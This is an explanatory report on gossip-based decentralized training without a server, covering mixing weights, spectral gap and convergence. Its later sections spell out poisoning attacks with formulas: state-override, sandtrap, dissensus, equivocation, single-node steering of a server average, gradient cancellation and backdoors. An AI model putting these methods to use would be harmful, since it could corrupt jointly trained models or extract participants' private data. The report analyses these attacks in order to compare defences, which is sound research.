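# Gossip-based decentralized training without a parameter server, and how it changes the threat from poisoned updates

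## How do nodes train a model together without a server?

In gossip training, a group of computers trains one machine-learning model together without a central computer to combine their work. Each computer, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and its own data. In each round, a node trains its copy a little on its data and sends it to its neighbours, the few nodes it has a direct link to. It then replaces its copy with an average of that copy and the ones it received. After enough rounds, all the copies are close to a single model that reflects every node's data, even though most pairs of nodes never exchange a message.

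Averaging models spreads what the nodes have learned, but it also spreads whatever a faulty or hostile node sends. A poisoned update is a message meant to damage or steer the models of the nodes that average it in. How much harm it does depends on which nodes average whose models, with what weights and how quickly. The training method determines all of these.

### A round with a server

Both server-based and gossip training use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, a computer draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would raise the error on that batch fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Each step is a little noisy because the batch is only a sample, but many thousands of steps bring the error down.

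The best-known form of server-based training is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, so that photos and typed text stay on the phone and only model updates leave it. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, a survey by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), describes a round of this method in three steps. First, the server sends the current global model to the nodes. Each node then trains the model on its own data and sends the result back. Finally, the server averages the returned models to produce the global model for the next round. It usually weights each model by how much data the node holds, so a phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100.

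The usual complaint about a central server is bandwidth, because all n nodes send it their models in every round. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared the traffic at the busiest machine. With a server, it grows in proportion to n. Without one, it grows only with the number of neighbours a node has, which is two in a ring of any size. The server is also a single point of failure, as He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) note in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. Some networks can't use a server, because a sensor with a weak radio can reach only nearby sensors. Participants must also trust the server's operator to combine the updates correctly, and Li and colleagues point out that a malicious or hacked server could corrupt the global model or leak sensitive information. They also list slower convergence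 and more difficult communication management as drawbacks of decentralization.

Data centres commonly train models without a server by using All-Reduce, an operation in which all the machines jointly compute the exact average of their updates and each ends up with the same result. Every machine has to take part in every operation, so the slowest one delays the rest. In gossip training, each node instead averages only with its neighbours and relies on repeated rounds to approximate the average across all nodes.

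### A round without one

Write x_i(t) for the parameters of node i at the start of round t. The node computes a gradient g_i(t) on a batch of its own data and takes a local step with learning rate η, the number that sets the length of the step:

y_i(t) = x_i(t) − η g_i(t)

It sends y_i(t) to its neighbours, receives theirs, and forms a weighted average:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij y_j(t)

The sum runs over node i itself and its neighbours. W_ij is the mixing weight that node i gives to node j's parameters, and it is zero when the two have no link. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020) analyse this form in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*. Lian and colleagues put the steps in the opposite order. A node averages first and then applies a gradient that it computed at its old parameters, so it can compute the gradient while the models are still in transit.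 Their proof covers either order.

Nodes send each other their model parameters rather than gradients. With a server the distinction hardly matters, because every node starts the round from the same model, so anyone who knows a node's change can work out its new model. Gossip nodes start from different models. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPICE* that if a receiver added a neighbour's change to its own model, it would not get the neighbour's model, and the change would do nothing to bring the two models closer together.

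The weights W_ij form a table with one row and one column per node, the mixing matrix W. The theory asks three things of it beyond having no negative entries: it is symmetric (W_ij = W_ji), every row sums to 1, and every column sums to 1. The row condition makes each new model a true average, so nodes that already agree go on agreeing. The column condition does something less obvious. Add up the averaging formula over all nodes, and the model y_j turns up once in each of its neighbours' averages and once in its own, with a total weight equal to the sum of column j. That sum is 1, so averaging moves parameters around the network without shifting their mean. The mean model therefore changes only through the gradients:

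x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − η × (the average of all g_i(t))

This is almost the same step a server would take if it averaged every node's gradients, except that each node computes its gradient at its own model instead of at the mean model. The resulting error depends on how far the models are from their average, which is called the consensus distance. Much of the theory of gossip training is about keeping this distance small. The analysis also assumes that every node follows the formula. A node that sends parameters it did not obtain by training can move the mean to any value.

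Somebody has to choose the weights, and without a coordinator the nodes must do it themselves. In 2006 Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, gave a rule that needs only local knowledge. If d_i is the number of neighbours of node i, then for any two linked nodes

W_ij = 1 / (1 + max(d_i, d_j))

and each node keeps whatever remains of its row for itself. Every node counts its neighbours and tells them the count, and that is enough. Nobody needs a map of the network, or even its size.

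The maximum in the formula makes two neighbours give each other the same weight, which preserves the average. Suppose that a hub has nine neighbours and that one of them is a leaf connected only to the hub. If every node gave equal weight to itself and each neighbour, the leaf would give the hub a weight of 1/2, but the hub would give the leaf only 1/10. The hub's starting value would then count for too much in the final agreement, and Xiao and colleagues note that this rule fails to preserve the average. Under the Metropolis rule, the weight is 1/10 in both directions and the leaf keeps 9/10 for itself. The rule also limits the weight a neighbour can gain by lying about how many neighbours it has, because a node with d_i neighbours never gives it more than 1/(1 + d_i). Honest nodes cannot control the weights a dishonest node applies on its own side, as He and colleagues observe.

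### Four nodes in a ring

In a small example of this averaging, four nodes form a ring, 1–2–3–4 and back to 1, and each model is a single number. Every node has two neighbours, so the Metropolis rule gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour and 1/3 to the node itself. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 start at 0, node 4 starts at 12, and the nodes average their values without taking gradient steps.

| Rounds completed | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Squared distance from the mean |
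|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 |

The mean is 3 throughout. The squared distances from it start at 9, 9, 9 and 81, which add up to 108. After one round they are 1, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. Node 2 is opposite node 4 and has no link to it, so it is still at 0 after the first round. Node 4's starting value of 12 affects it only in the second round, through nodes 1 and 3.

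Each round divides the squared distance by nine, and so the distance by three. In general, the spectral gap γ is the largest number for which one round of averaging always reduces the distance from the mean to at most (1 − γ) times its previous value. In this example, 1 − γ is 1/3, so γ is 2/3. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) gives the result for the squared distance, which after t rounds is at most (1 − γ)^(2t) times its starting value. The gap is 1 when a single round produces full agreement, as happens when every node gives equal weight to all nodes, including itself, and 0 when some disagreement never fades.

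The spectral gap gets its name from the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the nodes that averaging multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. The pattern in which all nodes are equal has eigenvalue 1, since averaging leaves it unchanged. Every other pattern is some form of disagreement, and the one that fades most slowly has the next-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The spectral gap is 1 minus that absolute value. On the four-node ring, the other eigenvalues are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, so the distance falls by the same factor each time. On larger networks, some disagreements fade quickly, while those between distant regions last longer.

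The spectral gap depends on the weights as well as on the links. The graph Laplacian describes the links alone. It is a matrix L with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two nodes have a link, and 0 elsewhere. The first row for the ring is 2, −1, 0, −1. Multiplying L by the nodes' values gives, for each node, the sum of its differences from its neighbours. Node 4 starts at 12 between two zeros, so its entry is 24. Subtracting a third of that takes it from 12 to 4, as in the table. Averaging with all weights 1/3 is therefore the same as subtracting L/3 times the values, so W = I − L/3, where I is the identity matrix.

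The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0. The second-smallest, μ2, is called the algebraic connectivity, and on this ring it equals 2 (the four eigenvalues are 0, 2, 2 and 4). It is zero exactly when the network is split into separate pieces, and small when the network is easy to cut in two. Removing one link from the ring, which leaves a line of four nodes, lowers μ2 from 2 to about 0.59 and the spectral gap under Metropolis weights from 0.67 to about 0.20. μ2 can be low even when every node has many neighbours. If two groups of ten nodes, each fully linked inside, are joined by a single link, every node has at least nine neighbours but μ2 is only about 0.17.

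Papers on this subject define "spectral gap" differently. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses it for the ratio of μ2 to the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which would be 1/2 on the ring. This report always uses it for the quantity defined by how much one round shrinks the distance.

### From sensors to language models

Gossip averaging is older than its use in machine learning. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) studies it for networks of cheap sensors, such as thermometers spread over a small area, each with a slightly wrong reading. The best estimate of the temperature is the mean of all the readings, but the sensors have little power and no central unit to compute it. In the basic algorithm, a node wakes at a random moment and contacts one neighbour, and both replace their values with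 the average of the two. Boyd and colleagues proved that the time to agreement depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the process, the same kind of quantity that sets the gap on the ring.

By 2009, researchers in control theory had combined averaging with gradient steps, but they mostly treated the method as a compromise for networks that could not support a server. That view changed in 2017, when Lian and colleagues presented decentralized parallel SGD, the algorithm behind most later work. They proved that it could make as much progress per round as server-based training while reducing the load on the busiest machine, and they tested it on up to 112 graphics processors. It ran up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralized versions on slow networks, and at about the same speed on fast networks, where communication was not the bottleneck. In one test, they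 trained a 32-layer image classifier over ordinary office Ethernet. One machine needed about 80 epochs to reach a given training loss, four machines needed about 20, and sixteen needed about 5, with no loss of accuracy on test images.

For years after that, theory advanced much faster than practice. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) still describes practical adoption as limited, especially for language models. The paper's method, GASLoC, lets nodes take many local steps between exchanges and then swap models with one or two randomly chosen partners. With 30 local steps per exchange, it came close to DiLoCo, a leading low-communication method that depends on All-Reduce, and it was much faster in wall-clock time when one node had a poor connection. SPICE, which followed in November 2026, cuts traffic further by sending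 only a selected fraction of the parameters in each message. On a language model with 134 million parameters, trained on 2.7 billion tokens across 32 copies, it reached a lower final loss than the other gossip methods in the comparison while sending less data. Gossip training of language models works, but the published evidence comes from well below the scale of the leading systems of 2026.

### How fast training converges when every node is honest

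Local gradient steps pull the models apart, because each node follows its own data, and averaging pulls them back together. If the local steps add at most s to the consensus distance in each round, and averaging then multiplies the total by 1 − γ, the distance settles at or below s(1 − γ)/γ. On the four-node ring, this limit is s/2. On a ring of 100 nodes with the same weights of 1/3, γ is only about 0.0013, and the limit is roughly 760 times s. The nodes can lower the limit by taking shorter steps, since s is proportional to the learning rate, but they then learn more slowly, which is how a small spectral gap slows training.

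Lian and colleagues measured progress by the squared length of the gradient at the mean model, averaged over the run, which approaches zero as training settles. After K rounds with n nodes it is at most of the order of

1/K + 1/√(nK)

provided that K is large enough. For long runs the second term dominates, and it is the same as for server-based training: with four times as many nodes, training needs a quarter of the rounds to reach the same accuracy. The spectral gap does not appear in the rate at all. It hides in the words "large enough". When all nodes draw on the same data, the guarantee starts once K exceeds a multiple of n⁵/γ², and when their data differ it starts at a multiple of n⁵/γ⁴. On a ring γ shrinks like 1/n², so the thresholds grow like n⁹ and n¹³. Doubling the ring would multiply the required number of rounds by 512 in the first case and by 8,192 in the second. These figures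 come from a proof technique and not from measurement, and Lian and colleagues thought that the exponents could probably come down.

The analysis by Koloskova and colleagues is sharper, and it separates the causes of delay. To bring the same measure of progress down to ε, the number of rounds needed is, up to constants and under their simplest noise assumptions,

σ²/(nε²) + (ζ + σ√p)/(p ε^(3/2)) + 1/(p ε)

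Here σ is the noise in each node's gradients, and ζ measures heterogeneity, the degree to which the nodes hold different kinds of data and so compute different honest updates. The number p is the counterpart of the spectral gap for squared distances. It equals 1 − (1 − γ)², which is 8/9 on the four-node ring. It is 1 when every node is linked to every other, and it shrinks like 1/n on a grid that wraps around at its edges and like 1/n² on a ring.

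Only the later terms contain p. When the target is strict (ε very small) and the gradients are noisy, the first term outweighs them and the shape of the network barely matters. The second term multiplies heterogeneity by poor connectivity, so ζ/p is large when nodes with different data are in a network that mixes slowly. Koloskova and colleagues showed that, for a simple class of problems, this kind of slowdown is unavoidable for any scheme with fixed weights unless it averages over all nodes at once. Their 2020 experiments, on a least-squares problem with 25 nodes, matched the formula. A ring, a wrapped grid and a complete network all needed about the same number of rounds when noise was high, but the ring was much slower when there was no noise and the nodes had different data.

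Later work has qualified the role of the spectral gap in two ways. Changing partners at random in each round removes the ring's disadvantage, because the effective gap then stays roughly constant as the network grows, as Cagnasso and colleagues prove for GASLoC. The gap is also a reliable guide to how quickly values spread and even out, but it can fail to predict how well a model trains when all nodes hold the same kind of data, according to a 2023 result by Vogels and colleagues cited in the SPICE paper. Nodes normally do hold the same kind of data in language-model training.

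### When some nodes are not honest

Everything so far assumes honest nodes, which follow the protocol. A Byzantine node may deviate from it in any way. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers, and it covers accidents as well as malice. Gaucher and colleagues list faulty software, corrupted local data and hacked machines among the causes. In the model that He and colleagues use, Byzantine nodes collude, and they know the data, the algorithm and the current models of all the honest nodes. They can influence honest nodes only through the messages they send, because they cannot change an honest node's state or tamper with messages between honest nodes. Few real attackers would know so much, but a defence that works against these nodes also works against weaker attackers.

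An attacker can produce a poisoned update in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its own training data, for instance by swapping the labels on images, and then follows the protocol exactly. Its message is the true result of an SGD step on false data, which limits how extreme the message can be. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the message itself and can send any list of numbers, whether or not any data could have produced them. Someone who can tamper with a hospital's records but not its software can only use data poisoning, while someone who controls the software can use either method.

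*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) sorts known attacks by aim into those that make everyone's model perform badly and those that corrupt the model in a specific way. The best-known example of the second kind is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify ordinary signs correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. Measuring accuracy reveals a model that performs badly overall, but it can miss a backdoor because the model does well on every input without the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data or by poisoning the model directly.

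Without a server, a gossip node sends its parameters to each neighbour separately, so a Byzantine node can also send different updates to different neighbours in the same round.

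## What changes when no single party combines the updates?

A server can compare all the nodes' updates before it uses any of them, whereas a gossip node sees only its neighbours' models and must judge them by itself. Gossip also allows a Byzantine node new attacks, such as sending different updates to different neighbours. But there is no longer one machine whose corruption would ruin every node's model at once.

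| | Server-based training | Gossip training |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest? | The server, and usually most of the nodes | No particular node, but each honest node needs enough honest neighbours |
| How much does one node's message weigh? | 1/n in everyone's model | Its mixing weight in each neighbour's model, and nothing elsewhere in that round |
| Can a node send inconsistent updates? | No, but a corrupt server can send nodes different models | Yes |
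| What does an attacking node see? | The global model, from which it can work out the sum of the others' updates | Each neighbour's model |
| Can it single out a victim? | No, because every node receives the same model | Yes, among its neighbours |
| What can a defender compare? | All n updates, unless encryption hides them | Only its neighbours' models |

### Trust in the server

Research on poisoned updates usually assumes that the server is honest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), one of the first studies of the problem, assumes in a footnote that the server is reliable. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still assumes an honest server and a majority of honest nodes. Under those assumptions, the server only has to find the bad updates among the n it receives.

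A dishonest server makes any such check worthless. In the threat model of *PRoVeFL* (2026), a malicious server can drop or alter updates, or send the nodes an incorrect global model. It can also send different models to different nodes in the same round. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) used this to extract private information in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the attack takes only slight changes on the server's side. Inconsistent messages were therefore a known threat before gossip became a concern, but removing the server lets every node send them rather than just one machine.

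A corrupt server also has more power than any single gossip node. Nodes start the next round from whatever model the server sends, so that model has a weight of 1. A model from a Byzantine gossip node gets only its mixing weight in the receiver's average, and the rest of the weight goes to the receiver's own model and those of its other neighbours.

Some designs keep the server role but do not depend on every server being honest. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) runs copies of the server on several machines. It needs at least 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so four copies can tolerate one that is corrupt. PRoVeFL divides the work between two or more servers and needs only one of them to be honest. Gossip training removes the server role. According to *Giskard* (2026), poisoned models are harder to detect and stop without a central authority.

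### Different messages for different neighbours

Equivocation means sending inconsistent updates to different nodes. Suppose two honest nodes and one Byzantine node are all linked to each other, every mixing weight is 1/3, and each model is a single number. The honest nodes hold 4 and 6. If the Byzantine node sends the same number v to both, both compute (4 + 6 + v)/3, so they agree exactly, however harmful v is. If it sends 0 to the first and 10 to the second, they end up at 3.33 and 6.67, which is further apart than they started, although their mean is still 5. Neither honest node can detect the inconsistency alone, because neither sees what the other received.

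The same freedom lets an attacker target a single node. Raynal and colleagues describe a "sandtrap" attack that cuts one node off from what its neighbours have learned while the others go on training. A node in server-based training can't do this, because its single update reaches everyone through the same global model. It can still target particular participants through the content of its update, for example with a backdoor whose trigger appears only in one hospital's images.

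Gossip also exposes more information about each node, because nodes receive their neighbours' individual models instead of one combined model. Many gossip algorithms let nodes choose their neighbours, and Raynal and colleagues point out that an attacker could then connect to every node and observe everything. An attacker could not do this in a network of short-range radios, where it can only connect to nodes within range.

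The defender, by contrast, has fewer updates to compare. A server can compare all n updates, unless secure aggregation encrypts them so that it can read only their sum, but a gossip node receives only a handful. If two groups of nodes hold different data and are joined by a single link, the node at each end receives only one model from the other group and can easily mistake it for an attack, even when it is honest.

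Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, ran the same backdoor attacks with and without a server. With a server, three defences kept the attack's success rate at about 16–21%, with accuracy on ordinary inputs of at least 94%. One of them was M-Krum, a version of a rule by Blanchard and colleagues that keeps the updates closest to the other updates most like them. Other server-side defences did much worse, with attack success rates of up to 84%. In gossip training, both the adapted server defences and the methods designed for gossip failed with as few as 15% of nodes attacking, especially when nodes held different kinds of data. Each node's smaller view of the updates may not be the only cause, because the gossip nodes in these experiments also started from different models, whereas a server sends every node the same starting model.

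### Why the share of Byzantine nodes stops being the right measure

With a server and equal weights, the share of Byzantine nodes measures the threat well. If 15% of the nodes are Byzantine, they contribute 15% of the total weight in the global model, which every node uses. In a gossip network, the share of Byzantine neighbours varies from node to node. The standard set-up in BackDFL has 20 nodes, each with 10 randomly assigned neighbours, and 3 of the nodes are attackers. An honest node has 1.6 Byzantine neighbours on average, but about one honest node in eight has all three. For that node, 30% of the incoming models are poisoned, twice the share of attackers in the whole network.

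He and colleagues therefore call the overall fraction of Byzantine nodes irrelevant in gossip training. They replace it with the Byzantine weight, the total mixing weight that an honest node i gives to its Byzantine neighbours:

δ_i = Σ W_ij, summed over the Byzantine neighbours j of node i

δ_max is the largest of these values among the honest nodes, and much of the theory depends on it. Gaucher and colleagues use the same kind of measure. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) use such a measure in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* to work out which nodes an attacker would most like to control.

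On a ring of 100 nodes with all weights equal to 1/3, a single Byzantine node has two honest neighbours. Each of them has a Byzantine weight of 1/3, and the other 97 honest nodes have a Byzantine weight of zero. If 30 nodes in a row are Byzantine, only the two at the ends have honest neighbours, so again two honest nodes have a Byzantine weight of 1/3 and the rest have zero. The Byzantine nodes in the middle can't get anything to honest nodes that the end nodes could not send on their own, so honest nodes face the same attack from these 30% of nodes as from the single one.

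If the 30 attackers instead spread out with at least two honest nodes between them, 60 of the 70 honest nodes have a Byzantine neighbour. The largest Byzantine weight is still 1/3, but the honest nodes are now split into 30 stretches that can reach each other only through an attacker. Byzantine weight therefore has to be paired with a measure of how well the honest nodes are connected to each other, such as the spectral gap or the algebraic connectivity of the network without the Byzantine nodes.

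Weight is the natural unit because attackers can send inconsistent updates. He and colleagues explain that a Byzantine node can send a different message along each link, so one attacker linked to 50 honest nodes can behave like 50 attackers with one link each. On a complete graph, where every node is linked to every other and all weights are equal, each honest node's Byzantine weight equals the share of Byzantine nodes, so that share works as a measure again.

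### The argument that gossip can never be more robust

Raynal and colleagues argued in 2023 that decentralized training is less robust than training with a central server, for every network and every robust aggregation rule (a way of combining messages that limits or discards suspicious ones). Advocates of decentralization had described it as the more robust design. Raynal and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to Byzantine nodes, while the survey by Li and colleagues also uses it to mean having no single point of failure, and a network can easily have one without the other.

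Their argument starts with how much weight each node's contribution carries. If a server limits the size of each contribution, a node has an influence of 1/n on the global model, where n is the number of nodes. In a gossip network, its influence on each model it reaches is about one over the number of neighbours. This is much larger than 1/n in most networks, because they are kept sparse to save communication. Adding links reduces the influence, but only to 1/n even on a complete graph, so gossip can at best match the server.

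Raynal and colleagues then argue that gossip is still not quite as robust as training with a server. A Byzantine node in a gossip network can copy any attack that works against a server by sending the same poisoned update to everyone. Unlike a node under a server, it can also send different updates to different neighbours, pick a victim and study its neighbours' individual models. Better defences don't remove this disadvantage, because a server can run any robust aggregation rule that a gossip node can, and can apply it to all n updates. Finally, they judge a network by its least protected node, since an attacker can choose to target that one.

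### Two experiments with nine nodes

Raynal and colleagues tested two steps of the argument with eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node. In both experiments, the nodes used plain averaging, which combines models according to their mixing weights without checking the models.

The first experiment measured the effect of connectivity. The Byzantine node used the dissensus attack, which He and colleagues designed to push each neighbour away from the other models it receives. The nodes started in a ring. The experimenters then added links between the honest nodes until each had four honest neighbours, and then until every honest node was linked to every other. The attacker kept the same number of neighbours throughout. The consensus distance was largest on the ring and smallest on the complete graph, so more links between honest nodes weakened the attack.

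However, each added link had two effects that the experiment can't separate. It lowered the attacker's weight at neighbouring nodes, and it helped the honest nodes average away their disagreements, which would have reduced the consensus distance even without an attacker. The experiment also can't compare gossip with a server, where the consensus distance is always zero because there is only one model.

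The second experiment made that comparison on a complete graph, where the attacker's weight is 1/9 with or without a server, so any remaining difference should come from inconsistent updates. Raynal and colleagues designed a simple "noisy attack" for this test. In gossip training, the Byzantine node sends each neighbour a mix of 95% that neighbour's own update and 5% random noise. Against a server, it can send only one message, so it sends a noisy copy of the honest nodes' average. The gossip nodes' accuracy fell below that of the server's global model.

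A little algebra shows where the damage comes from. Let m be the average of the eight honest updates, θ_i the update of node i, and z the noise. The server computes

(8m + 0.95m + 0.05z)/9

and gossip node i computes

(8m + 0.95θ_i + 0.05z)/9

Averaged over the honest nodes, the second expression equals the first. In both cases the noise replaces about 0.6% of the mean model in each round. But every gossip node keeps about 11% of its distance from the mean, while honest averaging on a complete graph would remove all of it. The attacker's updates agree with each node's own model, so the nodes never fully converge. This matters more when the nodes hold different data, as in these experiments, where each held different classes of handwritten digits.

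Another test in the same paper makes this result less important in practice. When the nodes used either of two robust aggregation rules, the noisy attack no longer worked on the complete graph, and accuracy stayed above 75% and extremely close to the server's. On a ring, where each node receives only two updates, the same rules left the nodes with inaccurate models. Raynal and colleagues therefore have good evidence that sparse networks are more exposed. But they tested one simple attack on nine nodes, which can't show how large the gap between the complete graph and the server would be against a stronger attacker.

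### Steering a server with a single node

The comparison is less favourable to the server when the server does not limit contributions. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that a single Byzantine node can make a plain average equal any vector it likes. If U is the result it wants and V_1 to V_(n−1) are the honest updates, it sends

V_n = nU − (V_1 + … + V_(n−1))

The honest updates cancel, so the average is exactly U. Raynal and colleagues' "state-override" attack uses the same formula in gossip training, but replaces 1/n with the mixing weights and does a separate calculation for each neighbour. Gaucher and colleagues observe that plain gossip averaging is vulnerable to this attack in much the same way as plain averaging at a server.

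The formula needs only the sum of the honest updates, so an attacker does not have to see each one. The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that a node can estimate this sum by subtracting its own contribution from the previous global model, because honest updates change little from round to round near the end of training.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, turned this idea into an attack that works from the second round. The server in their set-up adds up the gradients g_1 to g_N from all N nodes and moves the model from θ_0 to

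θ_1 = θ_0 − η(g_1 + … + g_N)

Every node receives both models, θ_0 and θ_1. The attacker divides θ_0 − θ_1 by the learning rate η to get the sum of all the gradients, then subtracts its own to get the sum of the others'. In the next round it sends a gradient of its own minus that sum, which undoes the others' previous step. It repeats this every round, so each of the others' steps stays in the model for only one round. The attacker doesn't need to know η in advance, because it can estimate η after one round.

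They tried this with five nodes, each holding two of the ten classes of handwritten digits. Whichever node attacked, the global model scored 0.00% on the other nodes' digits and between 94% and nearly 100% on the attacker's own. Without an attack, it scored between 66% and 96% on each node's pair of digits. The theory assumes that every node takes part in every round and that the server adds up the gradients without checking them, so it describes an undefended system.

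Seeing individual updates is therefore less of an advantage than Raynal and colleagues suggest, at least under plain averaging. A server even makes the attack easier, because the attacker has only one sum to cancel and the server gives every node the information needed to find it. In a gossip network, each victim receives a different sum. Raynal and colleagues note that the state-override attack becomes possible once the attacker knows every update the victim receives, which it does if it is linked to all of the victim's neighbours.

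Their comparison of weights also depends on the server limiting the size of each contribution. If gossip nodes set limits too, a neighbour in a sparse network still has more weight than the 1/n that each client has with a server. If neither the server nor the nodes set limits, one attacker can take complete control in both settings.

### More harm to a few nodes or less harm to everyone

Giving each neighbour's message a larger weight need not increase its effect on the network as a whole. Suppose 1,000 nodes have four neighbours each, and one Byzantine node shifts its message by a fixed amount. With a server, every model moves by 1/1,000 of that amount. In a gossip network with Metropolis weights, four models move by 1/5 of it and the rest do not move in that round. The average movement across the gossip network is therefore 0.8/1,000 of the shift, slightly less than with a server.

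This holds whenever the weights that all nodes give to the Byzantine node add up to no more than 1, as they do if it reports its number of neighbours truthfully. But it can gain influence by reporting fewer neighbours than it has. If a Byzantine node has 100 neighbours, each of which has two neighbours in all, then under the Metropolis rule each should give it a weight of 1/101, for a total of about 1. If it claims to have only two neighbours, each gives it 1/3 and the total rises to about 33. The rule's cap on each single weight still holds, but the attacker now has about 33 times as much effect on the average model as it should. A node that knows only its own links cannot check the claim.

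A poisoned update also takes longer to spread in a sparse network, because it has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, and a backdoor may fade on the way. Gabrielli and Tolomei treat a server as equivalent to a complete graph, because a poisoned update that gets past it reaches every node in a single round. So a Byzantine node can copy any attack that works against a server, as Raynal and colleagues say, but may not get the same result. Their claim that gossip is never more robust than training with a server is convincing if the server is honest and robustness is judged by the least protected node. They have not established it for the average node after a limited number of rounds, and it does not cover systems whose server might be the attacker.

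### Can training do without a trusted server?

He and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2022, writing that the trusted server "can be removed without significant slowdowns". The claim is about speed, and it comes from comparing two mathematical guarantees. Their method, ClippedGossip, measures how far each neighbour's model is from the node's own and shortens any difference above a set length before averaging. On a complete graph, the number of rounds it needs to reach a target ε is, up to constants,

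(σ²/ε²)(δ + 1/n) + ζ/ε^(3/2) + σ^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + 1/ε

where δ is the Byzantine weight, and σ and ζ again stand for gradient noise and heterogeneity. The best server-based method in their comparison needs only the first and last of these terms. As in training without attackers, the first term dominates when the target is strict, so the two methods then need about the same number of rounds. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the heterogeneity term shrinks tenfold relative to the first term.

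Both methods also leave an error of the order of δζ². On other networks, the error bound for ClippedGossip rises to δ_max ζ²/γ², where γ is the spectral gap of the honest nodes' network. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 100 times as large as on a complete graph with the same Byzantine weight and heterogeneity. The guarantee also requires δ_max to be small compared with γ². Gaucher and colleagues add that the clipping length used in the proof depends on which nodes are Byzantine, information that no real node has. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical rule that the proof does not cover.

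The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues proved that a well-defended complete graph can train about as fast as a well-defended server. Raynal and colleagues' test with robust aggregation suggests that the two are also similar in accuracy, although a stronger attack could override the models of nodes that used clipping on two sparser networks. Both groups found that poor connectivity helps the attacker, and He and colleagues recommend adding random links to reduce the problem. A complete graph, however, requires far more communication. With 1,000 nodes, a server-based round takes 2,000 messages, one in each direction for every node, while a complete gossip network needs 999,000.

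## What can a dishonest neighbour do to the nodes it talks to?

Under plain averaging, a Byzantine neighbour can set a node's model to any value if it knows the other models the node is averaging. With the same knowledge, it can stop the node from learning from anyone else, or make honest nodes' models diverge. Robust aggregation rules limit how far one message can move a model, but small pushes in the same direction add up over many rounds.

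### Overwriting a neighbour's model

Suppose that a node holds 2 and has two neighbours, an honest one at 4 and a Byzantine one, and that all three weights are 1/3. For the node to end the round at 0, the three values must add up to 0, so the attacker sends −6. This is the state-override attack. In general, a Byzantine node b that wants node i to end up with the model T sends it

m_i = (T − Σ_j W_ij y_j) / W_ib

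where the sum runs over node i itself and its honest neighbours. The honest models cancel, as in the attack on a server's plain average. Dividing by W_ib makes up for the attacker's limited weight, so a smaller weight gives no protection under plain averaging. It only makes the attacker's message more extreme.

The attacker can replace all its neighbours' models with its own in the same round. The neighbours then pass that model on to their own neighbours as if it came from honest training.

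Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, used the attack to steal training data. The attacker replaces the victim's model with parameters designed to make the victim's next update reveal its training examples. One round later, the attacker reconstructs images from that update. The same method could install a backdoor or fill the model with random numbers, because the formula works for any T.

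### Holding a node still or pushing it away

The sandtrap attack of Raynal and colleagues is a state-override in which T is the victim's own model. In the example, the attacker sends 0, and the average of 2, 4 and 0 is 2, so the victim's model stays at 2. The victim keeps training on its own data, but nothing from its honest neighbours reaches its model. The attacker sends its other neighbours an average of honest models that leaves out the victim's.

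In the dissensus attack of He and colleagues, each Byzantine neighbour of node i sends

m_i = y_i + (ε/δ_i) Σ_k W_ik (y_i − y_k)

where the sum runs over the node's honest neighbours, δ_i is its Byzantine weight and ε sets the strength of the attack. After averaging, the node's new model is

x_i = y_i + (ε − 1) Σ_k W_ik (y_i − y_k)

When ε = 1, the second term is zero and the node does not move, so a single attacker sends the same message that a sandtrap victim receives. When ε is above 1, the node moves away from its honest neighbours. The earlier example, in which a Byzantine node sent 0 and 10 to nodes at 4 and 6, was dissensus with ε = 2.

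| Message to the node at 2 | What it does | The node's new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest message | 3 |
| 0 | Sandtrap, or dissensus with ε = 1 | 2 |
| −1 | Dissensus with ε = 1.5 | 1.67 |
| −6 | State-override with target 0 | 0 |

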